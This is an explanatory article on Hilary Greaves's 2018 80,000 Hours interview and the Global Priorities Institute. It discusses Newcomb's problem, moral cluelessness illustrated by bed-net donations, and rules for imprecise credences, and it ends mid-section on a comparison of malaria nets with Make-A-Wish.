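# Hilary Greaves on Moral Cluelessness and the Global Priorities Institute: the 2018 80,000 Hours Interview

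## What was the interview about, and what was the Global Priorities Institute for?

Hilary Greaves is a professor of philosophy at the University of Oxford who works on ethics, decision theory and their overlap with economics. On 23 October 2018 she was the guest on episode 46 of the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The host, Robert Wiblin, was then director of research at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Greaves was the first director of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, then less than a year old, where philosophers and economists studied how someone with limited resources can do the most good. *Philosopher Hilary Greaves on moral cluelessness, population ethics, probability within a multiverse* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) includes a full transcript. The conversation covers how far ignorance of long-run effects should trouble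 a decision-maker, how to value future populations, how to act when unsure which moral theory is right, and what the new institute was for.

80,000 Hours reissued the recording, which runs for about 2 hours 49 minutes, in April 2021 as the eighth of ten episodes in *Effective Altruism* (2021), a series for newcomers. By then the podcast's archive had grown too long for new subscribers to work through, according to the launch post, *Launching a new resource*.

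The interview uses some terms without explaining them. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 30% chance of rain has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 in 10 chance of saving 50 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 5 lives saved, which is higher than that of a project certain to save 4.

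Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources, and the movement around that project. Greaves complains that philosophers often mistake it for a branch of utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest sum of welfare. She thinks it requires only a moral outlook with some room for making the world better, and many people in the movement see it as worthwhile rather than as an obligation.

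In the interview, Greaves uses "longtermism" to mean the view that most of the value of our actions, or at least of the best ones, lies in the far future. In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019) trace this view to the assumptions that all the consequences of an act count, including the indirect ones, and that a given harm or benefit counts equally wherever and whenever it occurs. On these assumptions, effects on distant generations may outweigh all nearer effects, because sentient life could last for a very long time.

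Greaves names discounting first when asked where critics push back. Economists rightly give less weight to future goods if people will be richer, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person. The dispute is about discounting welfare itself. At a rate of 1% a year, the welfare of someone living a thousand years from now counts for about 1/21,000 as much as the same welfare today, and the case for longtermism mostly disappears. Greaves reports that moral philosophers almost unanimously reject such a discount. She also names population ethics, particularly the question of whether it is a loss if a life never begins. Wiblin also raises doubt about whether the future will be good on balance, and she agrees that this is partly a question for philosophers.

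### From physics to ethics

Greaves came to these questions from the philosophy of physics. She took a degree in physics and philosophy and then worked on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which a measurement splits the world into branches and every possible result happens on some branch. That seems to leave no room for probability, because if results A and B are both certain to happen, it is hard to see how each can have a chance of one half. Greaves responded by asking what anyone needed probability for. She argued that nothing is missing if there is a measure over the branches that gives the A-branches a half and the B-branches a half, and if it is rational to weight the consequences of each result by that measure when deciding what to do. She told Wiblin she considers this an open and shut case, though she also said that many-worlds is a minority view among philosophers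 of physics and that she had been somewhat out of the field for ten years.

By then she had tenure, and she felt she was writing each new article because it followed from the last one. She had been drawn to philosophy by a practical interest in reasons for acting. The switch took two or three years, during which she avoided colleagues who might ask what she was working on. Some of her earlier training was still useful, since she already knew decision theory and had more mathematics than most philosophers, which made it easier to work with economists.

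### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Greaves explains to Wiblin at some length, is the standard demonstration that "maximise expected value" is not a complete instruction.

You face two boxes. The transparent one contains £1,000, and the opaque one contains either £1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday, a very reliable predictor of your decisions predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

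| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Take both boxes | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence about what is in the box, so it calculates expected value using the probabilities you would have after learning what you chose. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × £1,000,000 + 0.01 × £0 = £990,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × £1,000 + 0.01 × £1,001,000 = £11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and with these sums it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

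The case for taking both boxes is a dominance argument, meaning that one option does better in every possible state of the world. The predictor acted yesterday, so the £1,000,000 is either already there or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields £1,001,000 instead of £1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields £1,000 instead of nothing. Causal decision theory calculates the value of each option by counting only what the act causes. If *p* is your credence that the million is already in place, taking one box is worth *p* × £1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × £1,000,000 + £1,000, so taking both is worth £1,000 more whatever *p* is.

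Greaves takes both boxes. She thinks most people who have considered the problem for long are causal decision theorists like her, though she acknowledges that it remains controversial. The drawback of her position is that, with a good predictor, people who reason as she does nearly always leave with £1,000, while people who take one box nearly always leave with the million. Causal decision theorists reply that the million was never there for two-boxers to win, and that no choice they could have made would have put it there.

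Wiblin suspects that the puzzle relies on a feeling that today's choice can change yesterday's prediction. Greaves disagrees. Nothing in the story runs backwards in time, and predicting people is ordinary. She can predict, for example, that Wiblin will drink coffee in the next ten minutes. She does accept his suggestion that a causal decision theorist might want to commit herself in advance. Someone who learns today that she will face the boxes tomorrow, before the predictor has made her forecast, has a causal reason to commit to taking one box, since the commitment will cause the million to be there. But committing to a policy is a different act from carrying it out, and a person can approve of the commitment without approving of one-boxing when no commitment exists.

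Greaves's intuition comes more easily in a parallel case, the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking itself does no harm. Evidential reasoning counts against smoking, because choosing to smoke is a sign that you have the lesion. Greaves finds this less plausible than the case for taking one box, though she cannot say why. She regards the two problems as structurally very similar, so anyone who would take one box but also smoke needs to explain why they treat the two differently.

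The "psychopath button" is a bigger problem for her own side. Pressing it kills every psychopath in the world, which you would welcome unless you are one. You are almost certain you are not, but you are also confident that only a psychopath would press it, so either choice gives you a reason to regret it. Greaves leans towards the approach of the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, who allows mixed acts, such as pressing with a probability of one third, and looks for a mixture you would still endorse after choosing it, but she finds parts of this approach deeply unsatisfying.

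She was less enthusiastic about functional, timeless and updateless decision theory, three proposals from people working on AI. In 2018 she doubted that anyone had stated them rigorously enough to make them serious competitors. Her institute's later record does not resolve that doubt. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) still has a heading for causal and non-causal decision theories among its open issues, and no title in the institute's final publication list names any of the three. This does not rule out progress elsewhere.

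Greaves extended the dispute from action to belief. In a 2006 paper, she and a co-author had proved that someone who wants to maximise the expected accuracy of her credences should update them by conditionalisation. This means that when she learns a piece of evidence, she should adopt the credences she previously held conditional on that evidence. Because the result applies decision theory to belief, with accuracy as the thing of value, it raises the question of which decision theory to use.

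She tests the causal version with an example. You can see one child playing on the grass, and ten more children, who can read your mind, are in a playhouse round the corner. If you are certain that the first child is there, each of the ten will toss a coin and come out on heads. If you are certain that the first child is not there, all ten will come out. Believing that the first child is there earns full marks for that belief but at best half marks for your belief about each of the others, for a total of 6 out of 11. Denying it earns nothing for that belief but full marks for the other ten, for a total of 10 out of 11. A causal theory that maximises total accuracy therefore favours denying what you plainly see. This is true even if you care only about the accuracy of your present beliefs, because you hold all eleven beliefs now.

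Greaves found that no existing decision theory, when adapted to belief, matched ordinary judgements about what is rational to believe. This depressed her because it suggests that rational belief is not about aiming at good states, even when the good is truth.

### The plan for the institute

That paper was about five years old when the interview took place, and Greaves had since moved to subjects closer to effective altruism. She thought her abstract work, like other abstract research, was valuable enough to justify some public funding, but she did not claim it was the best use of a life. The institute was her attempt to do more useful research. It opened in January 2018 with a £2 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the effective altruism movement, and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Global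 Priorities Institute*.

Its founders openly wanted to win academics over to effective altruism (EA). In *A research agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (2017), Greaves and William MacAskill, a fellow Oxford philosopher, observed that most academics had never heard of EA and that many of those who had were hostile to it. Part of the institute's mission was "to gain widespread acceptance of the core tenets of EA throughout academia".

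Greaves says the team began by listing every topic on which someone might write a useful academic article, which produced a document of about 50 pages. From this they picked longtermism as the first theme. Many effective altruists believed, for instance, that a longtermist should try to prevent human extinction rather than speed up economic progress. As far as Greaves knew, nobody had rigorously shown why.

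One kind of paper would take something effective altruists already believe and test whether the argument for it holds up when stated precisely. The other kind would address questions to which effective altruists did not think they knew the answer. Greaves thought moral philosophers had spent too much time on whether anyone is obliged to do the most good, and she wanted more work on the problems facing people who have already decided to try. The team chose topics together and assigned each paper to whoever was best placed to write it, which she contrasts with an academic culture of trying to look clever.

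Wiblin asks whether it is worth spending years publishing ideas the movement already has. Greaves answers that lecturers build their courses from the academic literature. There was hardly any literature on these ideas, so students came across them on websites and in pubs, if at all. Many of the students who did rejected the ideas, and she expected a more rigorous treatment to persuade more people. Some of those students would later lead countries. Academics also have a more direct influence, because governments consult experts when considering a policy.

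This is a plausible account of how ideas spread, but Greaves offers no measurements to support it, and her expectation about persuasion depends on the ideas being right. Careful scrutiny can also make an argument lose supporters. The Global Priorities Institute later told fellowship applicants that it deliberately worked with several hypotheses about how research might bring about change, which seems more defensible.

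Economists were especially important to the institute because Greaves thinks governments listen to their expert advice more than to that of philosophers, but they were hard to find. The institute had about four full-time researchers in philosophy and a smaller, part-time team in economics. In the first round of applications for its 2019 summer visits, philosophers filled all their places and economists half of theirs. Greaves blames the pressure to publish, which she believes is harsher in economics, and the narrower range of work that economics journals accept. An economist needed a strong personal commitment to go against those incentives.

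Wiblin asks what might put a donor off funding the Global Priorities Institute. Greaves replies that a donor might think clever people in the effective altruism movement have already worked out the big picture, which is to focus on the long term and therefore on threats of extinction. On this view, the remaining questions are messy and empirical, such as which technologies are most dangerous and what to do about them, and tidy academic papers will not help answer them. Greaves does not try to refute this. She says a donor who thinks this way should fund the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre across the hall that studied such risks and took its findings directly to policymakers. She saw the two institutes' work as a division of labour and thought both parts extremely valuable.

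### What the institute did

The objection depends on the big picture having been settled, and the institute's own publications are evidence that it was not. Its staff and affiliates made the case for longtermism, but they also produced David Thorstad's "Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk" and a paper by Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden arguing that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models. A donor could still reply that academic disagreement is easy to produce and matters only if it changed funding or policy, which the publication list cannot show.

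Some of the improvements that came from rigour were small. In 2017 Greaves and MacAskill defined longtermism as the view that long-run effects are the main determinant of the *value* of our actions. In the 2019 version, this became *differences* in value. The change matters because we choose between options by comparing them. If every option had the same enormous effect on the far future, that effect would make up most of each option's value but give you no reason to prefer any of them.

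The 2019 agenda also dropped the language of winning acceptance. The mission was now to conduct and promote academic research on how to do good most effectively, with no mention of the movement. Greaves had told Wiblin a few months earlier that the institute already avoided the term "effective altruism" when writing its agenda, but that description doesn't fit the 2017 text well. The scope narrowed too. Longtermism became the main focus for at least two years, and animal welfare, a core topic in 2017, moved to an appendix of topics to take up later. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020) kept the focus on longtermism in their version of the agenda and sorted the questions into those for philosophers, those for economists and those for both.

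The institute's economics research was slow to catch up. In its *Update on the Global Priorities Institute's (GPI) activities* at the end of 2019, the institute was still hoping for significantly more progress in economics soon. The next director, Eva Vivalt, was an economist on leave from the University of Toronto. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she noted that the economics research had so far been mostly theoretical. She wanted more empirical research and a wider network of outside economists, and she was looking at psychology and AI.

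By November 2024 the institute had replaced its single research agenda with three, for philosophy, economics and psychology, as the announcement *New Global Priorities Institute research agendas* explained. One reader objected to the place given to psychology, arguing that decisions about dangerous technologies depend far more on institutions than on individual minds. The philosophy agenda now had three main areas: the long-term future; the philosophy of mind and well-being, including which animals or future "digital minds" might matter morally; and the risks and opportunities of AI. The philosophers added that they were not collectively advocating any view, which was a big change from the institute's 2017 mission.

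The final publication list, which includes work by affiliates and by outsiders in the working paper series, has about 100 entries under philosophy, more than 40 under economics and 19 under psychology. The institute never achieved the symmetry between philosophy and economics that Greaves wanted, and outside affiliates wrote much of the economics. About a fifth of the philosophy entries and 8 of the psychology entries concern AI or digital minds, subjects she hardly mentions in her account of the plan.

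The list is also relevant to Wiblin's worry about speed. In 2018 Greaves had three papers under way. One, on moral uncertainty, appeared in a journal in 2023. Another, on the case for focusing on the long run, most closely matches "The Case for Strong Longtermism", which she and MacAskill were circulating by 2019 and which came out in a book in 2025. The third, on cost-benefit analysis, has no obvious counterpart in the list.

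The institute did better at bringing in young economists than its early recruiting troubles suggested. Its predoctoral programme, which offered research posts to people who had not yet begun a doctorate, had 14 placements, including at Stanford, Chicago, MIT, the London School of Economics and Zurich. If Greaves was right that influence works through the next generation, these people may matter more than the institute's papers, though it is far too early to tell.

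The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Greaves had suggested for the sceptical donor, had already shut in April 2024. 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* reported its staff's statement that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020. The Global Priorities Institute gave no reason in its own closing notice, and no first-hand account of the decision appears to be public. Open Philanthropy had made two further grants towards the Global Priorities Institute's running costs, worth £2,395,000 together, after an earlier round of support in February 2023.

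## When does ignorance of long-run effects leave us clueless?

Suppose you stop on your way home to help an old lady across the road. For the rest of the day, you will both be everywhere slightly later than you would have been. You will get in some people's way and miss others, and they will do the same to people you never meet. Some of these people will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is born. Everything that child does, including having children, traces back to your decision to stop.

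In *Cluelessness* (2016), the paper she summarises for Wiblin, Greaves uses this example to ask whether anyone can know which acts have the best consequences. She calls one act objectively better than another if the whole future that would follow it is better. The worry is that we never have any idea which of two acts is objectively better. Philosophers usually raise this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine whether an act is right. Greaves thinks almost everyone faces the problem, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

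### Two reassurances that fail

In the old lady example, the number of people whose existence depends on your decision grows with each generation, and the difference between what two possible children would do with their lives usually matters far more than one safe crossing. So G. E. Moore was wrong to suggest in 1903 that the effects of an act eventually become too slight to matter, and so was J. J. C. Smart, who later compared them to ripples on a pond.

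Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that we shouldn't expect the good and bad effects to cancel out over thousands of years. In a simple random walk, you start at zero and move up one step each time a fair coin lands heads and down one each time it lands tails. Many of the steps cancel, but the typical distance from zero still grows with the square root of the number of steps. On average it is about 80 after 10,000 steps and about 800 after a million. The distance *per step* shrinks, which may be why people expect cancellation, but the total determines which future is better.

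If helping the old lady is worth 10 steps, then after 10,000 steps there is a 46% chance that the other effects are bad enough to outweigh the help, and that chance approaches 50% as the walk continues. The model is crude, since real effects differ in size and one person's acts are not independent, but neither complication makes a near-perfect balance likely. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act is objectively better than another.

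Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, agrees that the effects grow, but thinks the objective comparison has a worse problem. Suppose you help the old lady instead of going to the pub. The pub visit never happened, so it has no consequences. We can ask what *would* have followed, but "if you had gone to the pub" does not specify the millisecond at which you would have walked in, and the identities of later generations depend on details like that. Hájek therefore thinks there is no truth about how good that future would have been. If he is right, there is also no fact about which act is objectively better, so we can't be ignorant of it.

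### Why the effects cancel in expectation

Greaves's solution is to compare expected values. Helping the old lady might lead, through some chain of accidents, to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century. But walking past might do so too, by an exactly similar chain, and you have no reason to think one more likely than the other. If you give each a credence of one in a billion, they cancel out when you compare the expected values, however terrible the dictator. Similarly, the average position of the random walk after 10,000 steps is zero, even though its average distance from zero is 80.

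You only need the difference between the two acts' expected values to reach this result, and the untraceable effects cancel out of that difference. Greaves calls this kind of case simple cluelessness, and she thinks it is no problem for practical decisions.

The philosopher James Lenman had already rejected this solution in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000). MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) reconstructs his main argument, which concerns actual consequences. The Holocaust changed who exists in every later generation, so a consequentialist can hardly know whether its total consequences were bad, and so can hardly know whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But we do know that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism is false. Judging acts by their expected value seems to avoid this problem, since the Holocaust's foreseeable effects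 were horrific and the rest cancel in expectation. Lenman objects that the cancelling relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal credence when the evidence doesn't favor one over another, and he thinks this principle is false.

He is right that the argument needs something like it. Without such a rule, we could not criticise someone who was 90% confident, for no reason, that any dictator would come from helping rather than from walking past. And the unrestricted principle does lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that every cover is a single colour. Your evidence does not favour "red" over "not red", so your credence in red should be 1/2. But if you list ten colours, it does not favour any of them either, so your credence in red should be 1/10.

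A defender could say that neither way of dividing up the possibilities is natural, so the principle does not apply to the book. Greaves accepts this for colours, but points out that continuous quantities often have several natural divisions. Suppose a 60-mile drive took between one and two hours. If you spread your credence evenly over the possible times, there is a 1/2 chance that it took less than an hour and a half, which means averaging more than 40 miles an hour. If you instead spread your credence evenly over the possible speeds, from 30 to 60 miles an hour, the chance is 2/3.

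Greaves replies that these paradoxes refute only the unrestricted principle. Almost any true principle is a special case of some false generalisation, so the failure of the general version is little evidence against the narrower ones. If you know nothing about a coin except that it has two sides, a credence of 1/2 in heads seems the only reasonable one. Medical statisticians often start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before they see any data, and someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting a doctor's account of a test result. Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), is less confident that anyone can justify the principle independently, but agrees that practical rationality requires it.

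Greaves admits that nobody knows how to state the correct restriction. Her case rests on intuition, but the road example supports it well. For every story in which helping leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does, through the same kind of mechanism. The ways of dividing up book colours can't be paired like this. She still lacks a test for borderline cases.

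Lenman says the visible consequences are a drop in the ocean next to the invisible ones. Another reply, in the MIT notes, is that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. Burch-Brown, in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we cannot trace what each act leads to. Chappell, in an essay also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, denies that ignorance could refute consequentialism, because what matters is a separate question from whether we can reliably bring it about.

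### The harder case: bed nets

None of this helps when there are specific reasons to expect an act to push the future in one direction, and other reasons to expect the opposite. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. A choice between acts A and B involves it when three conditions hold:

1. We have some reason to think that the unforeseeable effects of A would systematically tend to be much better than those of B.
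2. We also have some reason to think that those of B would tend to be much better than those of A.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes free insecticide-treated bed nets. GiveWell, which recommends charities based on their cost-effectiveness, has long ranked it near the top. The direct case for the nets is strong, because good data show that they prevent children from dying of malaria. But saving a child also affects the size of the population. The child may live another 60 years and have children of their own, while parents who expect their children to survive may choose to have fewer. If the overall effect is a larger population, some will say this does great harm because the world is overpopulated, while others will say that more people is a good thing.

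Greaves also cites a political worry from the writer Emily Clough. If foreigners pay for basic health services, governments in poor countries may provide less themselves, and citizens may stop demanding it. That could do lasting damage to health care in places the charity was trying to help.

The case that the world has too many people relies on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so the arguments are not symmetrical. No plausible rule requires us to split our credence evenly whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive. We therefore cannot use the principle of indifference to conclude that the effects cancel.

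A donation's expected value can depend heavily on the credence you choose. Suppose a donation has a measured benefit of 10 units and an unmeasured long-run effect, which is +1,000 with credence *p* and −1,000 otherwise. The donation's expected value is 10 + 1,000*p* − 1,000(1 − *p*), or 10 + 1,000(2*p* − 1).

| Credence *p* that the long-run effect is good | Expected value of donating |
|---|---|
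| 0.40 | −190 |
| 0.49 | −10 |
| 0.495 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.51 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 210 |

The expected value changes sign at *p* = 0.495. With no measured benefit it would change sign at 0.5, so the careful research behind the figure of 10 moves the threshold by half a percentage point. In a case of simple cluelessness, symmetry would fix *p* at exactly 0.5, and the donation would be worth 10. Here nothing fixes *p*, so someone who has read the arguments about population could reasonably settle on 0.48 or 0.55, which lead to opposite decisions. Greaves then asks whether someone in this position should have a single precise credence at all.

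The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the unmeasured effect being much larger than the measured one. If the unmeasured effect were only ±5, donating would be worthwhile whatever *p* was. Greaves believes the real ratio is very large, because the unmeasured effects include everything that happens after the first few decades.

### What should donors do?

According to Greaves, many people hold back from giving to effective charities, and others give less than they otherwise would, because they want more confidence that they are doing good. When Wiblin suggests that a donor could count the lives saved now and assume that the other effects cancel out, she says in Wiblin and Harris that she used to donate on roughly that basis. She began working on cluelessness because she came to find that picture seriously misleading. The unmeasured effects of bed nets might be good or bad,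 but she sees no reason to think they cancel out, even in expectation.

She told Wiblin that she nevertheless continued to follow GiveWell's recommendations. She thinks this is defensible for a donor who makes two judgements. One is that most of the expected long-run value comes through the lives saved, which GiveWell measures, and not through some side effect. The other is that saving lives is still good once all the later consequences are included. Clough's worry casts doubt on the first judgement, because the political damage would not come from the children's survival. The possibility of overpopulation casts doubt on the second, and Greaves remarks that a donor who thought extra people made the world worse would have reason to look for the charity that saved the fewest lives.

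She gives Wiblin a more honest description of what GiveWell's donors are already assuming, though she doesn't argue that either judgement is correct. The description is useful because donors can see from it what they would have to investigate, but it does not make the nets the safe choice that many of them suppose.

Greaves became much less confident about comparing charities that work on different problems. She used to think she could decide how much one human life mattered relative to a year of suffering for one cow, and combine that with each charity's results. Suppose you value a life saved as much as 100 cow-years of suffering prevented. If lives saved and cow-years prevented are only proxies for long-run value, you also need to know how much long-run value tends to come with each, and you can't get that from the 100-to-1 ratio. Counting lives saved may still help you choose between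 two charities that protect children in similar places, because the later effects of saving a life are probably similar.

### What GiveWell counts

Greaves wrote that the standard calculation for bed nets counted only the deaths of children under five, but this was not quite accurate even then. GiveWell's *AMF and Population Ethics* explains that its 2015 model also included gains in children's later incomes. In the November 2016 model, preventing deaths of under-fives accounted for only about 37% of the benefits, preventing deaths of older people for 36%, and higher future incomes for 27%.

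In 2014 GiveWell published *David Roodman's draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection*, a review it had commissioned on whether parents have fewer children when more of them survive. Roodman eventually concluded that where couples already limit themselves to about two children, each life saved leads to roughly one fewer birth, so the population barely changes. Where families are large, the drop in births is much smaller. The 2016 post applied this to Malawi, Ghana and Uganda, where women had about 5.2 children on average. A study of Uttar Pradesh in India, at a time when families there were slightly smaller, had found that 0.37 to 0.52 extra births followed the death of a newborn. On that rough basis, saving a child in the three African countries adds at least half a person to the population, before counting descendants.

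So evidence can reduce some of the uncertainty about bed nets. It helps us estimate how many people there will be, but does much less to show whether a larger population would be better or worse in the long run. GiveWell took no official position on population ethics. Each staff member entered their own figure for how bad a child's death is, and could account for replacement births in that figure. GiveWell invited readers who disagreed to enter their own values in the spreadsheet.

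GiveWell's simplified model of nets in Uganda, published in December 2023 in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, is broader than the calculation Greaves described but still has no line for population size. It starts with the deaths of under-fives and adds 15% for deaths of older people, 71% for long-term income gains and 38% for other benefits and downsides. It then subtracts 33% for "funging", the possibility that the money displaces other funders' spending. This adjustment covers some of Clough's worry, but not the idea that citizens will stop making demands of their governments. GiveWell also lists long-term income and the crowding out of other funding among its wider research questions in *Footnotes for “Research Strategy: Cross-Cutting”*.

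The model's best estimate is that nets do 18 times as much good as giving the money away in cash, with a 25th-to-75th percentile range of 7 to 27 times. That range does not include the uncertainty that concerns Greaves. GiveWell acknowledges that simulations capture only uncertainty about the quantities in a model, not about whether it is the right model. To address this, GiveWell consults other evidence, such as expert opinion and a charity's track record. These are sensible checks on whether the nets work, but they cannot show the nets' effects over the next thousand years.

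### Is any case really simple?

Greaves's reassurance about everyday acts depends on a real difference between helping the old lady and funding bed nets. Yim (2019) denies this difference in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*. The old lady might tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and children who hear such stories might grow up more generous. Some of them might become sympathetic to effective altruism and donate to charities like AMF. Helping her would therefore systematically tend to produce the kind of effects that Greaves considers complex. Yim expects further research to reveal similar tendencies in most acts that affect other people, and concludes that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

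This story has no equally plausible opposite, since it would be odd to expect that *refusing* to help would inspire the grandchildren to be generous. The difficulty remains even if we change the example so that you will certainly help the old lady and are only choosing between Monday and Tuesday. If people use social media slightly more on Tuesdays, helping on Tuesday makes it slightly more likely that someone will post about it and start the same chain of events.

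The defence that these chains are too unlikely to matter depends on how large their effects could be. In the calculation above, the credence *p* affected the decision only because the unmeasured effect was larger than the measured benefit. If the grandchildren's story has a one in a million chance of changing the outcome by 1,000 units in either direction, its expected size is at most 0.001, and even a small kindness outweighs it. But if the difference could be 10 billion units, the expected size could be as much as 10,000. Someone who thinks that the far future contains almost all the value at stake cannot dismiss such figures just because they are big.

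Yim's objection therefore succeeds against a division of acts into simple and complex, but it is weaker against a division between sources of ignorance. Helping the old lady changes who is later conceived in ways that favour neither option, and the argument from symmetry still covers these effects. Helping her may also spread kindness, with further effects that are not symmetrical. Greaves's definitions allow the division to be between sources, because she counts an effect as foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think one act makes it more likely, however improbable it is. On this reading, though, she has answered Lenman's worry about untraceable chains of accidents without showing that any ordinary act is free of the harder problem.

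Greaves comes close to conceding this herself. She says that cases meeting her three conditions are everywhere, such as going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine. Most people make such choices with incomplete guidance without being especially troubled, and she regards constant paralysis over them as a kind of pathology. She infers that donors who agonise over bed nets are either overreacting in the same way or bothered by something her three conditions do not identify.

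## What should someone do when the probabilities are unclear?

The simplest answer is that the donor should settle on a probability. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has a precise credence about everything that bears on her choice, even where the evidence doesn't fix a number. On the invented bed-net figures, with 10 units of measured benefit and a long-run effect of either +1,000 or −1,000, a donor whose credence that the long-run effect is good is 0.52 should give, and a donor whose credence is 0.48 should keep her money. On this view, neither donor has made a mistake or has a rational basis for feeling uneasy.

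Greaves attributes this answer to a sceptic and grants that it may be correct. When Wiblin asked her whether we just have to muddle through with our best guesses, she replied "Basically, yes", according to Wiblin and Harris. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a similar line. Its author is often deeply unsure about hard empirical questions but thinks others could reasonably reach a conclusion either way, and sees this as ordinary difficulty rather than a special philosophical problem.

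Greaves is bothered by how arbitrary the choice of number would be. In her talk *Evidence, cluelessness, and the long term*, Greaves (2020) imagines attempting an analysis of bed nets that covers every effect until the end of time. If she concluded that a larger population is good and spent 20% of her salary on increasing it, she would know that she could just as easily have guessed the opposite and spent the same money on reducing it. If another donor did guess the opposite, their donations would cancel out, when the two could have agreed on some third cause.

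The point about cancelling out is a weak objection to precise credences, because two people with precise credences can also see that they would gain from a deal. The arbitrariness is harder to dismiss, but it can't explain the discomfort alone, since people happily toss a coin between two equally good options. In lecture slides on the same material, Greaves suggests that the discomfort may arise because something important depends on the arbitrary choice. She has a misgiving about this explanation, because whichever credence the donor picks, the donor will then approve of the decision it leads to.

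### Three rules for imprecise credences

Greaves explores the alternative that the donor shouldn't pick a number at all. If the evidence does not favour some probability functions over others, perhaps the donor should stay neutral between them. A set of all these functions then represents her state of belief. Philosophers call this having imprecise credences.

Suppose the donor's set includes every value of *p*, the probability that the long-run effect is good, from 0.45 to 0.55. The expected value of donating then runs from −90 to +110, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The donor can't simply follow the rule "maximise expected value", because donating has the higher expected value for some values of *p* and doing nothing has the higher expected value for others. Greaves considers three replacements for this rule.

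| Rule | Its test for an act | Verdict on the bed nets |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Permissible if no other act has higher expected value on *every* function in the set | Giving and not giving are both permissible |
| Restrictive | Permissible if no other act has higher expected value on *any* function in the set | Neither is permissible |
| Supervaluational | Determinately permissible if no other act does better on *any* function; determinately impermissible if, on *every* function, some other act does better; otherwise indeterminate | Indeterminate for both |

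In the accepted manuscript of Greaves's paper, the first supervaluational clause has "all" where it should have "any". This looks like a slip, because with "all", nothing would be indeterminate when there are only two options. Her slides support the version in the table.

The rules disagree only when the set includes values both above and below the threshold of 0.495. If *p* ranged from 0.50 to 0.60, donating would be worth between 10 and 210, and all three rules would require it.

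Greaves judges the rules by whether they explain why donors feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule puts the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, the animal in the old story that starved between two equally good piles of hay. Most people in that position would just pick one. The restrictive rule creates an odd moral dilemma. Usually every option in a dilemma involves something abhorrent, such as a killing, but here the only thing wrong with either option is that the rule forbids it. If there is nothing more to say, the donor may as well just pick one here too.

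Greaves finds the supervaluational rule more promising. The donor wants to do what is permissible and has to do something definite, but there is no definite fact about whether each act is permissible. She can't justify tossing a coin by saying that both acts have the same moral status, because "indeterminately permissible" is arguably not a moral status. Greaves notes that the philosopher J. R. G. Williams disagrees with part of this, arguing that knowing an act is indeterminately permissible isn't enough to produce the discomfort.

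Even if she is right about the feeling, this is a strange way to choose a rule for action. A correct rule might leave people calm, and a donor who learns that it is indeterminate whether her gift is permissible still doesn't know whether to give.

Greaves's doubt about everyday choices, such as taking a job, also applies here. If people are right to make these choices calmly, the liberal or restrictive rule may describe them well enough, and the trouble with bed nets may have nothing to do with imprecise credences. She mentions one possible difference: someone who takes a job at least gets the salary, while a donor makes an optional sacrifice in order to do as much good as possible, so not knowing whether it does any good is particularly galling.

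### Bed nets or Batkid?

Mogensen's *Maximal cluelessness* (2019, published in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2021) uses imprecise credences to reach a conclusion that many effective altruists would find hard to accept. It compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-A-Wish, which arranges treats for critically ill children. In 2013 a boy who had finished treatment for leukaemia spent a day as "Batkid", fighting staged crimes in front of crowds in San Francisco. The event cost about $105,000, and an average wish costs about $7,500. GiveWell estimated at the time that the malaria charity could save a young child's life for about $4,500.

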